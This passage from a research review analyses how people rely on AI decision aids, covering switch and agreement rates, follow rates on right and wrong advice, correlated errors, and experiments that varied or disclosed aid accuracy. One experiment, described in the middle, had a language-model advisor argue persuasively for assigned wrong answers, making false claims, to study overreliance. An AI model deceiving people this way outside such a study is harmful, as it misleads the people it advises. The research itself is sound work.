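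The person's own accuracy matters just as much. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people classified book reviews as positive or negative and hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The AI was right on 84% of the book reviews and 87% of the hotel reviews. Without help, people were right on 88% of the book reviews but only 51% of the hotel reviews. The formula implies that when the person and the AI disagreed, the AI was right 42% of the time on book reviews and 87% of the time on hotel reviews. Although the two AI systems were almost equally accurate, refusing to switch was usually sensible for the book reviews and usually a mistake for the hotel reviews.

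The assumption of independent errors works well for these two datasets. It predicts disagreement on 24% of the book reviews and 49% of the hotel reviews, and the observed figures were 22% and 49%.

Averaged over all ten datasets, only the AI was right in 21% of cases, and only the person was right in 13%. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where only the AI was right and 20% of cases where only they were right. Switching thus corrected an error in about 7% of all cases and introduced one in about 3%. The AI's higher accuracy and people's greater tendency to switch when it was right contributed about equally to the ratio of corrections to new errors, since 21 to 13 and 34 to 20 are both about 1.6 or 1.7 to 1.

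Researchers often report the agreement and switch fractions together, as Raees and Papangelis found in their review. If nobody abandons an answer that the aid shares, the two are connected:

agreement fraction = initial agreement + (1 − initial agreement) × switch fraction

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond to advice from several AI systems at once. In one task, when the systems all agreed, participants' agreement fraction was 0.94 and their switch fraction was 0.65. These averages imply that participants had already given the same answer as the systems on roughly 83% of trials. Participants kept their own answer in about a third of the disagreements, so the agreement fraction alone makes them look more deferential than they were.

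Around five of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also report accuracy on trials that began with a disagreement. This measure accounts for who was right, but what counts as a good score depends largely on the aid's accuracy. With h = 0.7, someone who never switches scores 61% with an aid of accuracy 0.6 and 21% with an aid of accuracy 0.9. Someone who always switches scores 39% with the first aid and 79% with the second, so the experimenter's choice of aid determines which person appears to rely on it more appropriately.

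### The range of final accuracy

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how agreement, which it calls "adherence", limits final accuracy when people see the advice from the start and choose between two answers. The paper divides all trials into four groups, and the table gives each group's share in terms of the follow rates.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
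|---|---|---|
| Participant follows it | correct adherence: a·f_R | wrong adherence: (1 − a)·f_W |
| Participant overrides it | wrong overriding: a(1 − f_R) | correct overriding: (1 − a)(1 − f_W) |

Final accuracy is correct adherence plus correct overriding. In the paper's main example, an AI system is right on seven of ten trials and the participant follows seven of its ten recommendations. If those are the seven right ones, the participant gets every trial right. If the participant follows all three wrong recommendations and overrides three right ones, only four answers are right. Final accuracy can therefore range from 40% to 100%. A participant who follows 70% of recommendations without being able to tell right from wrong can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, which is worse than the 70% they would get by accepting every recommendation.

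For an agreement fraction A, the limits of final accuracy are:

lowest = |A + a − 1|, highest = 1 − |A − a|

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) had described such a range earlier, for an AI system that was right on two thirds of loan applications. The range narrows as the aid improves. When A equals a, it is 60 percentage points wide for an aid that is right 70% of the time, 20 points at 90%, and two points at 99%. With a very accurate aid, final accuracy is a poor measure of whether people caught the aid's errors, because catching or missing them hardly changes it.

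If people can't tell right advice from wrong, their expected final accuracy is (1 − a) + (2a − 1)A, where a is the aid's accuracy and A is the rate at which they agree with it. As long as the aid is right more than half the time, final accuracy rises with agreement, so a rise in final accuracy alone doesn't show that people have become better at spotting errors.

To beat an aid with accuracy a, a participant must follow a share of its advice greater than 2a − 1, which is 40% at an accuracy of 0.7 and 80% at 0.9. In the ten-trial example, a participant who follows seven recommendations chosen at random has an 18.3% chance of beating the aid by luck.

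Schoeffer and colleagues also use "over-reliance" in a sense that depends on the aid's accuracy. A participant over-relies if the agreement fraction A is greater than the aid's accuracy a, and under-relies if A is less than a. The participant with f_R = 0.9 and f_W = 0.5 agrees with an aid of accuracy 0.60 on 74% of trials, and so over-relies. With an aid of accuracy 0.95, the same participant agrees on 88% of trials, and so under-relies. The label changes at an accuracy of about 0.83, even though f_R and f_W stay the same.

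They propose a measure of the quality of reliance, Q, which is 0 if final accuracy is the lowest possible for a given A and 1 if it is the highest. The formula for Q includes the AI's accuracy, a, although they describe Q as independent of it and therefore suitable for comparing studies. The formula also implies that Q measures different things at different levels of agreement. When A is at most 1 − a, Q is the share of followed advice that is right. When A is above 1 − a but no greater than a, Q is the share of wrong advice that people override. When A is greater than a, Q is the share of overrides that are right. For the participant above, Q is 0.77 at an AI accuracy of 0.60, 0.56 at 0.80 and 0.50 at 0.95.

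The AI's accuracy affects the comparison of Q between two published experiments. In a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, the AI was right on 67.4% of trials and Q was 0.29 in one condition. In a 2024 experiment by Schoeffer and two colleagues, the AI was right on 57.1% and Q was 0.53 without explanations. Participants in both followed more advice than was right, so random overriding would have produced a Q equal to the AI's error rate, or 0.33 and 0.43. Only the 2024 participants did better than chance, but 0.10 of the 0.24 difference in Q would exist even if everyone had overridden at random.

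The share of followed advice that is correct has the same weakness, because it also depends on the AI's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues call the shares in the two experiments, 66.8% and 63.9%, comparable. In the first experiment, the share almost exactly matched the AI's accuracy, as it would if people followed advice at random. In the second, it was almost seven points above the AI's accuracy in that experiment.

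The four groups are less informative in tasks with more than two options, because a person can reject wrong advice and still be wrong. On Xu and colleagues' low-confidence questions, people who rejected an incorrect suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time.

### When overriding does more harm than good

The 240 participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, which was wrong about four of the cars. They overrode right advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. The paper concludes that overriding was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

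This is true of the experiment, but most of the imbalance comes from the AI's accuracy. The AI gave three times as many right recommendations as wrong ones, so someone who overrode at random would have introduced three errors for every one corrected. Participants did somewhat better, overriding 27.7% of the right advice (20.8/75) and 38.8% of the wrong advice (9.7/25). If these rates stayed the same, other accuracies would give the following results.

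| Aid accuracy | Overrides of right advice, as a share of all trials | Overrides of wrong advice, as a share of all trials | Errors introduced per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13.9% | 19.4% | 0.7 |
| 0.58 | 16.1% | 16.3% | 1.0 |
| 0.75 (the experiment) | 20.8% | 9.7% | 2.1 |
| 0.90 | 25.0% | 3.9% | 6.4 |

Overrides introduce as many errors as they correct when a × 0.277 = (1 − a) × 0.388, where a is the aid's accuracy, which gives about 58%. With a less accurate aid, the same participants would have corrected more errors than they introduced. The calculation is only a rough guide, because people who see more errors may well override more often.

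The experiment also lacked a condition without AI, so the adoption rate is unknown. Participants followed 61.2% of the wrong advice. If they would have misjudged about 61% of those cars without the advice, it had no net effect.

The researchers did prevent the aid's accuracy from distorting another comparison. The AI assessed each car once from its photographs and once from its technical details, and some participants saw whether the two assessments agreed. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. If accuracy had differed between the two sets of cars, people who treated both sets alike would still have agreed with the AI more often on one of them.

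When the assessments agreed, showing participants the agreement raised f_R from 70.8% to 80.0% and reduced the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments disagreed, showing the disagreement changed neither rate by more than a percentage point. Participants evidently took agreement as a sign that the advice was right, although in this experiment agreement did not indicate this.

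### When people and aids make the same errors

People and aids often find the same cases hard, so their errors are usually not independent. Shi and colleagues measure the overlap as a covariance:

c = share of cases that both get wrong − (1 − a)(1 − h)

If c is positive, both are wrong together more often than they would be by chance. In a two-option task, c adds itself twice to unaided agreement, once for the extra cases that both get wrong and once for the extra cases that both get right:

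agreement when ignoring the aid = a·h + (1 − a)(1 − h) + 2c

The rates of both kinds of disagreement fall by c. In Shi and colleagues' data, groups of three people were right on 62.5% of 3,957 questions and one AI model was right on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, the people would have been right and the model wrong on 21.7% of questions, and the reverse would have been true on 24.5%. The actual figures were 12.7% and 15.5%, so c is 9 percentage points. The researchers left out tasks that were easy for their screening model, and the overlap in errors may be different on those.

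*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also reports that the errors of people and language models are positively correlated, quite strongly in forecasting and more modestly in a set of social-science studies. Prompting the models to reason differently from people did not reliably remove the correlation. In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, a second unaided person was right in only 47% of the cases in which the AI was wrong and one unaided person was right.

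Assuming that human and AI errors are independent therefore makes aids look more influential than they are. The tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment agreed with the AI on 76.7% of responses when they saw its labels. The formula for independent errors predicts 61.8% agreement without the labels, which implies that they raised agreement by 15 percentage points. But the tutors' measured agreement without AI was 70.2%, so the rise was only 6.5 points. The formula's prediction was too low because the tutors, working without AI, misjudged 51.6% of the responses that the AI got wrong, compared with about 30% of all responses.

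The switch fraction is less sensitive to the overlap because c reduces both kinds of disagreement. The AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with the tutors' unaided answers, compared with 64% under independence. The overlap increases the share of disagreements in which the more accurate side is right, because both kinds lose the same number of cases and the larger one shrinks proportionally less.

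When people and the aid tend to err on the same cases, selecting more cases that the aid gets wrong also lowers h, people's unaided accuracy. Shi and colleagues' participants were right on 76% of the questions that the model got right and 37% of those it got wrong. At these rates, unaided accuracy would be about 57% in a sample where the model was right on half the questions, and about 72% in one where it was right on 90%. In a two-option task, people who ignored the model would agree with it 70% of the time in the first sample and 75% in the second. If errors were independent and h were fixed at 62.5%, they would agree with it 50% and 60% of the time.

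## How participants learn how often the aid is wrong

An aid's error rate can change people's behaviour only if they have some idea of what it is. Researchers can tell participants the aid's accuracy, or show them the right answer after each trial so they can count its errors. Participants who get neither have to notice the errors themselves. In each case, the accuracy they perceive may differ from the accuracy the experimenter set.

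### Noticing errors without help

Errors are easiest to notice when people know the answers. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on such a task. Participants played clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease by judging whether each tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got 10 wrong, an error rate of 16.7%. In the third experiment, people working without the AI misclassified only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong.

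At the end, participants guessed how often the AI had been wrong. The table also includes participants' guesses from *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), a lie-detection experiment in which people could rarely know the answer.

| Experiment | True error rate | What the researchers told participants | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 1 | 16.7% | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 27.3% |
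| | 16.7% | 80% of recommendations are correct | 35.0% |
| | 16.7% | nothing about accuracy | 22.3% |
| Experiment 2 | 16.7% | AI can be biased and make errors | 24.4% |
| | 16.7% | nothing about errors | 20.5% |
| Experiment 3 | 16.7% | AI can be biased and make errors | 20.0% |
| | 16.7% | nothing about errors | 19.3% |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 80%, 60% or 40% | nothing about accuracy | about 40% in each case |

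In the tissue task, every group overestimated the aid's error rate on average. However, the averages for experiments 2 and 3 include only participants who reported noticing errors, who made up 81% to 93% of each group. If the others had guessed zero, these four averages would range from about 16% to 23%.

Participants who guessed the AI's accuracy well still followed its wrong advice. In experiment 1, the students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy made the closest guess, but they misclassified 29% of the samples on which it was wrong. Because the task has only two answers, misclassifying these samples means giving the same answer as the AI, so 29% is their f_W, the follow rate on wrong advice. The rate was 20% among students who had read that 80% of recommendations were correct and 13% among those who had read that 20% were wrong. Only the difference between 29% and 13% was statistically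 significant, and only in the second half of the trials with wrong advice.

The guesses may also partly depend on how much people relied on the AI. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation usually believes it is right and so doesn't count it as an error. In experiment 3, participants who followed more wrong advice tended to consider the AI more accurate, but this correlation doesn't show which caused which.

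People who don't know the answers can still see how often the aid agrees with them. In a two-option task with independent errors, people who are right 80% of the time agree with a 60%-accurate aid on 56% of trials and with a 95%-accurate aid on 77%, so they can tell that the second aid is better. They would still underestimate its accuracy if they assumed every disagreement was the aid's mistake. People who are right only half the time agree with every aid on 50% of trials, so they can't use agreement to judge an aid's accuracy.

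In the lie-detection task, participants had to pick the one honest contestant out of three. Without help, they were right 35% of the time, barely more than the 33% expected from guessing. If people guess at random among three options, an aid agrees with them on a third of trials, regardless of its accuracy. This may be why participants expected the same accuracy from all three versions of the AI.

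### Disclosing the aid's accuracy

Bhattacharya and colleagues used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. Each of the 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw GPT-4's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers chose the transcripts so that GPT-4 was right on one, two or three of the five. They told half of the participants how many GPT-4 got right, as both a number and a percentage.

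| AI accuracy | Switch rate, not disclosed | Switch rate, disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, not disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | about 0 |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

Without disclosure of the AI's accuracy, people switched about equally often to all three versions of the AI. With disclosure, they switched significantly less often to the two less accurate versions, but not to the most accurate one. Participants who did not know the AI's accuracy expected it to get about three of the five transcripts right, so the disclosed accuracies of 20% and 40% were lower than people expected, while 60% was about what they expected. By the same reasoning, disclosure should increase reliance on an AI that is better than people expect, but the experiment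 didn't include one.

These switch rates are shares of all decisions, including those where the participant and the AI already agreed. If about a third of first guesses matched the AI's, as expected by chance, then without disclosure people switched in roughly 33% to 38% of disagreements. With disclosure, they switched in about 21% of disagreements with the least accurate version.

Each version of the AI came with its own five transcripts, so differences in results between accuracy levels could partly reflect the transcripts. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between disclosure and no disclosure, because both groups read the same transcripts.

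### Changing only the stated accuracy

Some researchers keep the aid the same and change only what they tell participants about it. The mix of right and wrong advice then stays constant, so any difference in agreement or switching comes from participants' beliefs about the aid.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 94 participants whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. Each participant judged 48 pairs without AI and 48 with AI under each of three labels, which gave the AI's accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. Participants believed the labels described different algorithms, but one model made all the predictions and was right on 92.7% of the pairs.

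With the AI labeled 70% accurate instead of 95%, participants' odds of a correct answer were 17% lower when the AI was right and about 44% higher when it was wrong. The lower label therefore made people reject more advice, both right and wrong. When the AI's accuracy was labeled unknown, their odds were about 55% higher than with the 95% label if the AI was wrong, and almost the same if it was right.

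Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three labels, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong on only 14 of the 192 pairs. Each participant saw three or four errors under each label, so the estimates for wrong advice are imprecise. Seeing all three labels may also have drawn participants' attention to the figures more than seeing a single label would have.

People judge an aid's reliability by what they observe as well as by the accuracy they are told. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which participants managed a simulated warehouse with an automated aid. The researchers told different groups that the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, but it was 75% reliable for everyone. The groups told 60% and 75% later underestimated its reliability, even though the second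 group had been told the correct figure. The group told 90% gave a more accurate estimate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expect automation to be perfect, so its errors weigh heavily in their judgement. This expectation would also fit the high guesses in the tissue task.

Better estimates of an aid's reliability don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Merritt and colleagues on people who adjusted their estimates and trust as an aid's reliability changed. That work found no evidence that these people performed better or caught more of the aid's failures.

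### Showing participants the right answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of feedback in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Most of the questions were hard enough that people did little better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

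In most conditions the advisor was a large language model. The researchers instructed it to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" advisor always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the advisor always argued against the participant's first answer. The table shows the share of participants who switched to the advisor's answer in that last conversation.

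| Experiment | Advice | Feedback after each question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI conversation | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI conversation | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI conversation | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | AI conversation | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3 | one-line AI hint | yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3 | one-line AI hint | no | 19% | not tested | 16% |
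| 4 | AI conversation | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4 | human conversation | yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In experiments 1 and 2, the last question was one the participant had felt unsure about, and the advisor was right about half the time, so the switch rates combine responses to good and bad advice. The 123 students who received feedback relied much less on the unhelpful assistant than on the helpful one, while another 128 who received no feedback relied on all three assistants about equally.

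Experiment 3 measured overreliance directly. The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Unlike in experiments 1 and 2, the researchers randomly assigned the 420 students to conditions with and without feedback. With feedback, 67% of students abandoned their right answer when the assistant was helpful, and 21% did when it was unhelpful. Without feedback, the rates were 38% for the helpful assistant and 48% for the unhelpful one, a difference that was not statistically significant. All four rates cover only trials on which the student's first answer was right.

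Feedback reduced overreliance on the unhelpful assistant from 48% to 21% but increased overreliance on the helpful one from 38% to 67%. With about 50 people in each group, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing the helpful assistant proved right four times seems to have made people more willing to follow it when it was wrong. Feedback may also have made them doubt themselves by showing that they had been confidently wrong on two of the first four questions.

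Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they see errors, rather than gaining trust from a good record. Experiment 4 mostly supports this. Before the AI had any record, it persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it. After four right answers, it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. The AI with a mixed record persuaded only 55%. But the rise from 38% to 67% in experiment 3 suggests that people can gain trust too.

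In experiment 4, a helpful record made little difference for human advisors. Many of these advisors knew little about the questions, so they may have been unable to explain right answers convincingly. The researchers did not tell participants whether their advisor was human, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised that it was an AI.

Participants without feedback were partly aware of the errors. In experiment 2, they rated how often the assistant had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging 3.0 for the helpful assistant and 4.0 for each of the other two. With feedback, in experiment 1, the corresponding averages were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6. In the first four conversations of experiment 2, participants who disagreed with the assistant switched to wrong answers 53% of the time and to right answers 83% of the time. They evidently doubted some of its claims, but this did not make them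 rely on it less in the last conversation.

The design made learning without feedback unusually hard. In every condition, the assistant agreed with two of the participant's first four answers and disagreed with two, so participants could not judge its accuracy from how often it agreed with them. Earlier researchers had found that people could learn an advisor's quality without feedback, and people might also learn this assistant's accuracy that way in a task where they are usually right.

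The clearest results also come from assistants that were always or never right before the last conversation, while most experiments on overreliance use accuracies in between. The mixed assistant is closer to the aids in those experiments, but when the researchers compared experiments 1 and 2, the difference between the helpful and mixed assistants did not depend significantly on feedback.

### When feedback has less effect

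In Holland and Neyedli (2025), *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, trust did not rise or fall with the aid's accuracy, even though participants saw the right answer after each of 300 trials. The 80 participants judged whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels. For one group, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%. Trust stayed about the same within each group, but was higher throughout in the group whose aid started at 100%.

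This experiment measured trust with a rating scale, so it doesn't directly contradict the results on reliance. Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's, which Holland and Neyedli interpret as a sign that people kept relying on it. The same pattern would appear if people followed the aid at a constant rate, because more accurate advice would make more of their answers correct.

Zhang and colleagues describe another experiment, by Pop and colleagues, in which people did adjust their estimates when an aid's reliability changed from 100% or 60% to 80%. Those who had expected high reliability were more sensitive to the change. People may find it harder to track several aids at once. When Zhang and colleagues mixed aids of different reliability at random from trial to trial, the differences in reliability affected performance less.

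### Stated against experienced accuracy

Participants may read one figure for an aid's accuracy and then see the aid perform better or worse than that. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach separated stated accuracy from observed accuracy in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in 40 speed dates would want to see their date again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

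The researchers told participants that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or gave them no figure. All four figures were true, because the researchers had trained a model with each accuracy. They chose 40 dates on which all four models made identical predictions. Participants got no feedback on individual answers. After 20 dates, they saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

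The stated accuracy affected how often people switched to the model's prediction both before and after this screen, but less afterwards. In a second experiment, the screen showed that the model had been right on either 100% or 55% of the first 20 dates. The stated accuracy still had an effect after people saw the 100% figure, but at most a very small one after they saw the 55% figure. In a third experiment, the accuracy people experienced affected their trust whatever the stated accuracy was.

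Yin and colleagues also found signs that people compared the model's accuracy with their own and trusted it more if it had done better than they had, except when it did much worse than its stated accuracy. Feedback on an aid may therefore affect people who are good at the task differently from people who are not, even if both see the same number of errors.

### Reporting what participants knew

Participants in two experiments can perceive an aid's accuracy very differently even if its programmed accuracy is the same. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment rated the AI's accuracy very highly despite its errors, perhaps because it had made none on the practice images. If the researchers had shown them the correct category after each image, the AI's error rate would still have been 30%, but the radiologists might have followed fewer wrong suggestions.

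What participants know about the error rate can also determine whether it appears to matter. The undisclosed half of the lie-detection experiment suggests that people rely on an AI that is right 20% of the time about as much as on one that is right 60% of the time. The disclosed half used the same AI guesses and transcripts but supports the opposite conclusion.

Researchers should therefore report the stated accuracy and its exact wording along with the error rate. They should also report whether and when participants received feedback, and whether the practice trials or first trials contained errors. Unaided accuracy matters too, because it affects how many errors people can notice on their own.

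Measuring perceived accuracy directly is harder. If researchers ask participants at the end how accurate the aid was, the answers partly reflect how much advice they accepted. If researchers ask before participants decide, the question may change the decisions, as it did with the least accurate AI in Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment. One solution is to ask a separate group that sees the same cases, advice and feedback, and to exclude that group from the analysis of reliance.

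## What experiments that varied the aid's accuracy found

If people rely more on better aids, they may also follow more of those aids' wrong recommendations. Researchers can test this by giving people the same task with aids of different accuracy and comparing f_W, the rate at which people follow wrong advice. Few report f_W, and many report only overall performance, which usually rises with an aid's accuracy even if people respond to every aid in the same way.

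### The estimated threshold of 70%

Early researchers on automation in aviation and military work studied how often an aid can be wrong before people would do better without it. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled experiments on automation that diagnoses a situation, for example by warning that two aircraft will come too close. They compared people's performance with and without each aid, then used regression to relate the difference to the aid's accuracy. They estimated that, on average, aids more than about 70% accurate improved performance and less accurate ones worsened it. Accuracy explained 41% of the variation in the difference across their 35 data points.

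Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describe this as an informal meta-analysis with four criteria for including an experiment. Participants had to have access to all the raw information the aid used. They had to work without an aid in one condition and with an imperfect aid in at least one other. The paper had to include enough detail to calculate the aid's accuracy. Participants also had to have seen the aid make errors in training, or at least know that it could be wrong.

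Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis more rigorously with 12 studies and estimated the threshold at 65% (95% confidence interval 39% to 72%). The interval supports the view that aids with accuracy well above 70% usually help, but it is too wide to show whether an aid with 50% accuracy helps or harms.

There is also little reason to expect one threshold for every task. An aid stops being useful when the errors it introduces outnumber those it corrects, which happens at this accuracy:

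threshold = loss ÷ (gain + loss)

The gain is how much more often people are right with the aid than without it when its advice is right, and the loss is how much less often they are right with the aid when its advice is wrong. For the participant in the earlier agreement table (h = 0.8, f_R = 0.9 and f_W = 0.5), the gain is 10 percentage points and the loss is 30, so the threshold is 75%. For someone who is right 60% of the time alone and follows 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, both are 20 points, so the threshold is 50%.

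Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, observe that people depend less on an aid as its accuracy falls, but may continue to depend on one below the threshold of about 75% even when they would do better to ignore it. Zhang and colleagues cite a command-and-control simulation experiment by Rovira and colleagues (2007) as an example of failures having more severe consequences when the automation is highly reliable.

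### Face matching with a strong and a weak aid

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested an aid whose accuracy was far below the 70% threshold. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, first on 84 pairs alone and then on another 84 with a simulated facial recognition system that labelled each pair "same" or "different". A control group did both halves alone. The researchers based the labels on a real system that had classified every pair correctly, and created errors by reversing its decisions on the pairs that were least clear-cut for the system. A strong version of the aid was wrong on 6 of the 84 pairs (92.9% accuracy) and a weak version on 38 (54.8%).

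In one experiment, with 136 participants, the researchers disclosed each aid's exact accuracy. In a second, with 148, they said only that the aid would be right on "most" trials. The table shows how participants' accuracy changed from the first half to the second. Its last column gives a prediction, explained below, for people who treat both aids alike.

| Aid accuracy | Disclosed? | Participants' accuracy alone | Change with the aid, in points (95% interval) | Predicted change |
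|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.9% | yes | 76.6% | +7.4 (5.2 to 9.6) | +6.3 |
| 54.8% | yes | 73.9% | −0.4 (−2.7 to 2.0) | −1.8 |
| 92.9% | no | 74.3% | +7.0 (4.3 to 9.6) | +7.1 |
| 54.8% | no | 76.0% | −1.0 (−3.1 to 1.2) | −2.4 |

The strong aid improved performance and the weak aid did no detectable harm, whether or not participants knew how accurate the aid was. Carragher and Hancock had expected the weak aid to impair performance. They think the second experiment suggests that people can judge an aid's accuracy to some degree without being told.

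That may be true, but the same results could appear if participants responded to both aids in the same way. The predictions in the table assume independent errors and use the average switch rates from Berger and colleagues' ten datasets for both aids (34% when only the aid is right and 20% when only the person is right). All four predictions fall within the 95% intervals. A somewhat selective person gains a lot from the strong aid and loses little to the weak one, even without noticing that they differ.

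The results rule out frequent blind switching. A participant who switched in a third of disagreements, regardless of who was right, would have lost about six or seven points with the weak aid.

Carragher and Hancock do not report f_R and f_W for the two aids, and the overall scores give little information about f_W. Participants who knew the strong aid's accuracy were right on 84.0% of pairs with its help, so they must have followed between 83% and 90% of its right labels. That score is consistent with any value of f_W, because the aid was wrong on only six pairs.

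Participants did little better with a more accurate aid. In two other experiments, the aid was right on 97.6% of pairs, but participants using it were right on only 83.5% in the first and 86.6% in the second. They would have scored 97.6% by accepting every label. They also followed some of its wrong labels, which in the first experiment lowered accuracy by about 10 points on pairs showing the same person and 12 points on pairs showing different people, compared with the change in the control group. Each participant saw only two wrong labels, so these figures are rough.

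Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, compared the same data with statistical models of how a person might combine their own judgement with an aid's. In the most efficient models, the person weights each judgement by its reliability, while in a much less efficient one, the person defers to the aid at random on half of the trials. Participants' performance was closest to that of the least efficient models tested.

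This standard is low. Someone who accepted the strong aid's label on a random half of the pairs and judged the rest alone would be right on about 85% of all pairs, compared with 84.0% for participants who knew the aid's accuracy. With the weak aid, the same strategy would give 64%, but participants were right on about 74%, so they were not using that strategy.

In an earlier experiment, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids with accuracies from 60% to 96%. Participants discriminated better with the most accurate aids but used the less accurate ones more efficiently. The researchers attributed this to a reluctance to use imperfect automation. A person can therefore follow an accurate aid more than an inaccurate one and still follow it too little to get the best score.

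### Games and noisy images

In *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents' Advice?*, Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis (2024) had participants play Connect Four, a game in which each player tries to line up four discs. Before each turn, participants proposed a move, saw an AI agent's recommendations, and then chose what to play. The researchers gave the agents low, medium or high amounts of training. Participants improved with the highly trained agent but soon stopped improving because they relied on it uncritically. They relied too little on the less trained agents.

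Both halves of this result compare people's reliance with the amount that would have helped them, so neither gives f_R or f_W. If people accept a skilled agent's moves without scrutiny, f_W should be high when the agent errs. But people who rely "too little" on a weaker agent could be rejecting its good moves while still accepting some of its bad ones.

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, trained three versions of an image classifier: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Each of the 135 participants worked with one version and sorted 192 distorted images into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". For each image, they answered, saw the classifier's advice, answered again, and then saw the right answer.

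On average, participants improved with all three classifiers, even the one that was less accurate than they were. A less accurate classifier could still help because participants could keep their own answer when they were sure of it. They switched answers less often when they had been confident, and more often when the image was noisier. With 16 categories, some of the classifier's mistakes may also have been easy to recognise.

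Some participants saw the classifier's confidence in each category. Seeing it raised the odds of switching to the classifier's advice by 56% with the worst classifier and lowered them by 30% with the best. The odds of a correct final answer fell by 23% with the worst and rose by 14% with the best. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the worst classifier's confidence scores misled people because those scores matched its accuracy least well. The way an aid presents its advice can therefore change, or even reverse, the difference in reliance between accurate and inaccurate aids. The researchers did not separate switches to right advice from switches to wrong advice.

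### Separating right advice from wrong

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared an aid that was 65% reliable with one that was 90% reliable. The 193 participants, mostly students, chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions, after the aid recommended one. They also judged whether the aid's information was accurate, and received feedback after every mission. At the start, they read that the aid was either "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable" but not perfect, so the two groups differed in what they were led to expect as well as in what they experienced.

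Reliability here means the share of missions on which both the information and the recommendation were right. The aid sometimes recommended the right vehicle despite faulty information, so its recommendations were right more often than its reliability of 65% or 90%. At most 42 recommendations were wrong in the 65% condition, and at most 12 in the 90% condition.

In each condition, half of the participants saw a basic display of the aid's reasoning, and the other half also saw how the aid had calculated each score. With the basic display, people scored more "hits" with the 90%-accurate aid than with the 65%-accurate aid, but their responses to wrong recommendations did not differ significantly. With the detailed display, hits did not differ significantly, but people correctly rejected 76% of the less accurate aid's wrong recommendations and 65% of the more accurate aid's, so f_W was 24% and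 35% respectively.

The rise in f_W is weak evidence on its own. It was significant in a planned one-sided test (p = 0.02), but the overall effect of reliability on f_W across both displays was not significant (p = 0.11). The effect of reliability on f_W also did not differ significantly between the displays. With the 90% aid, f_W was almost the same for both displays (35% and 33%).

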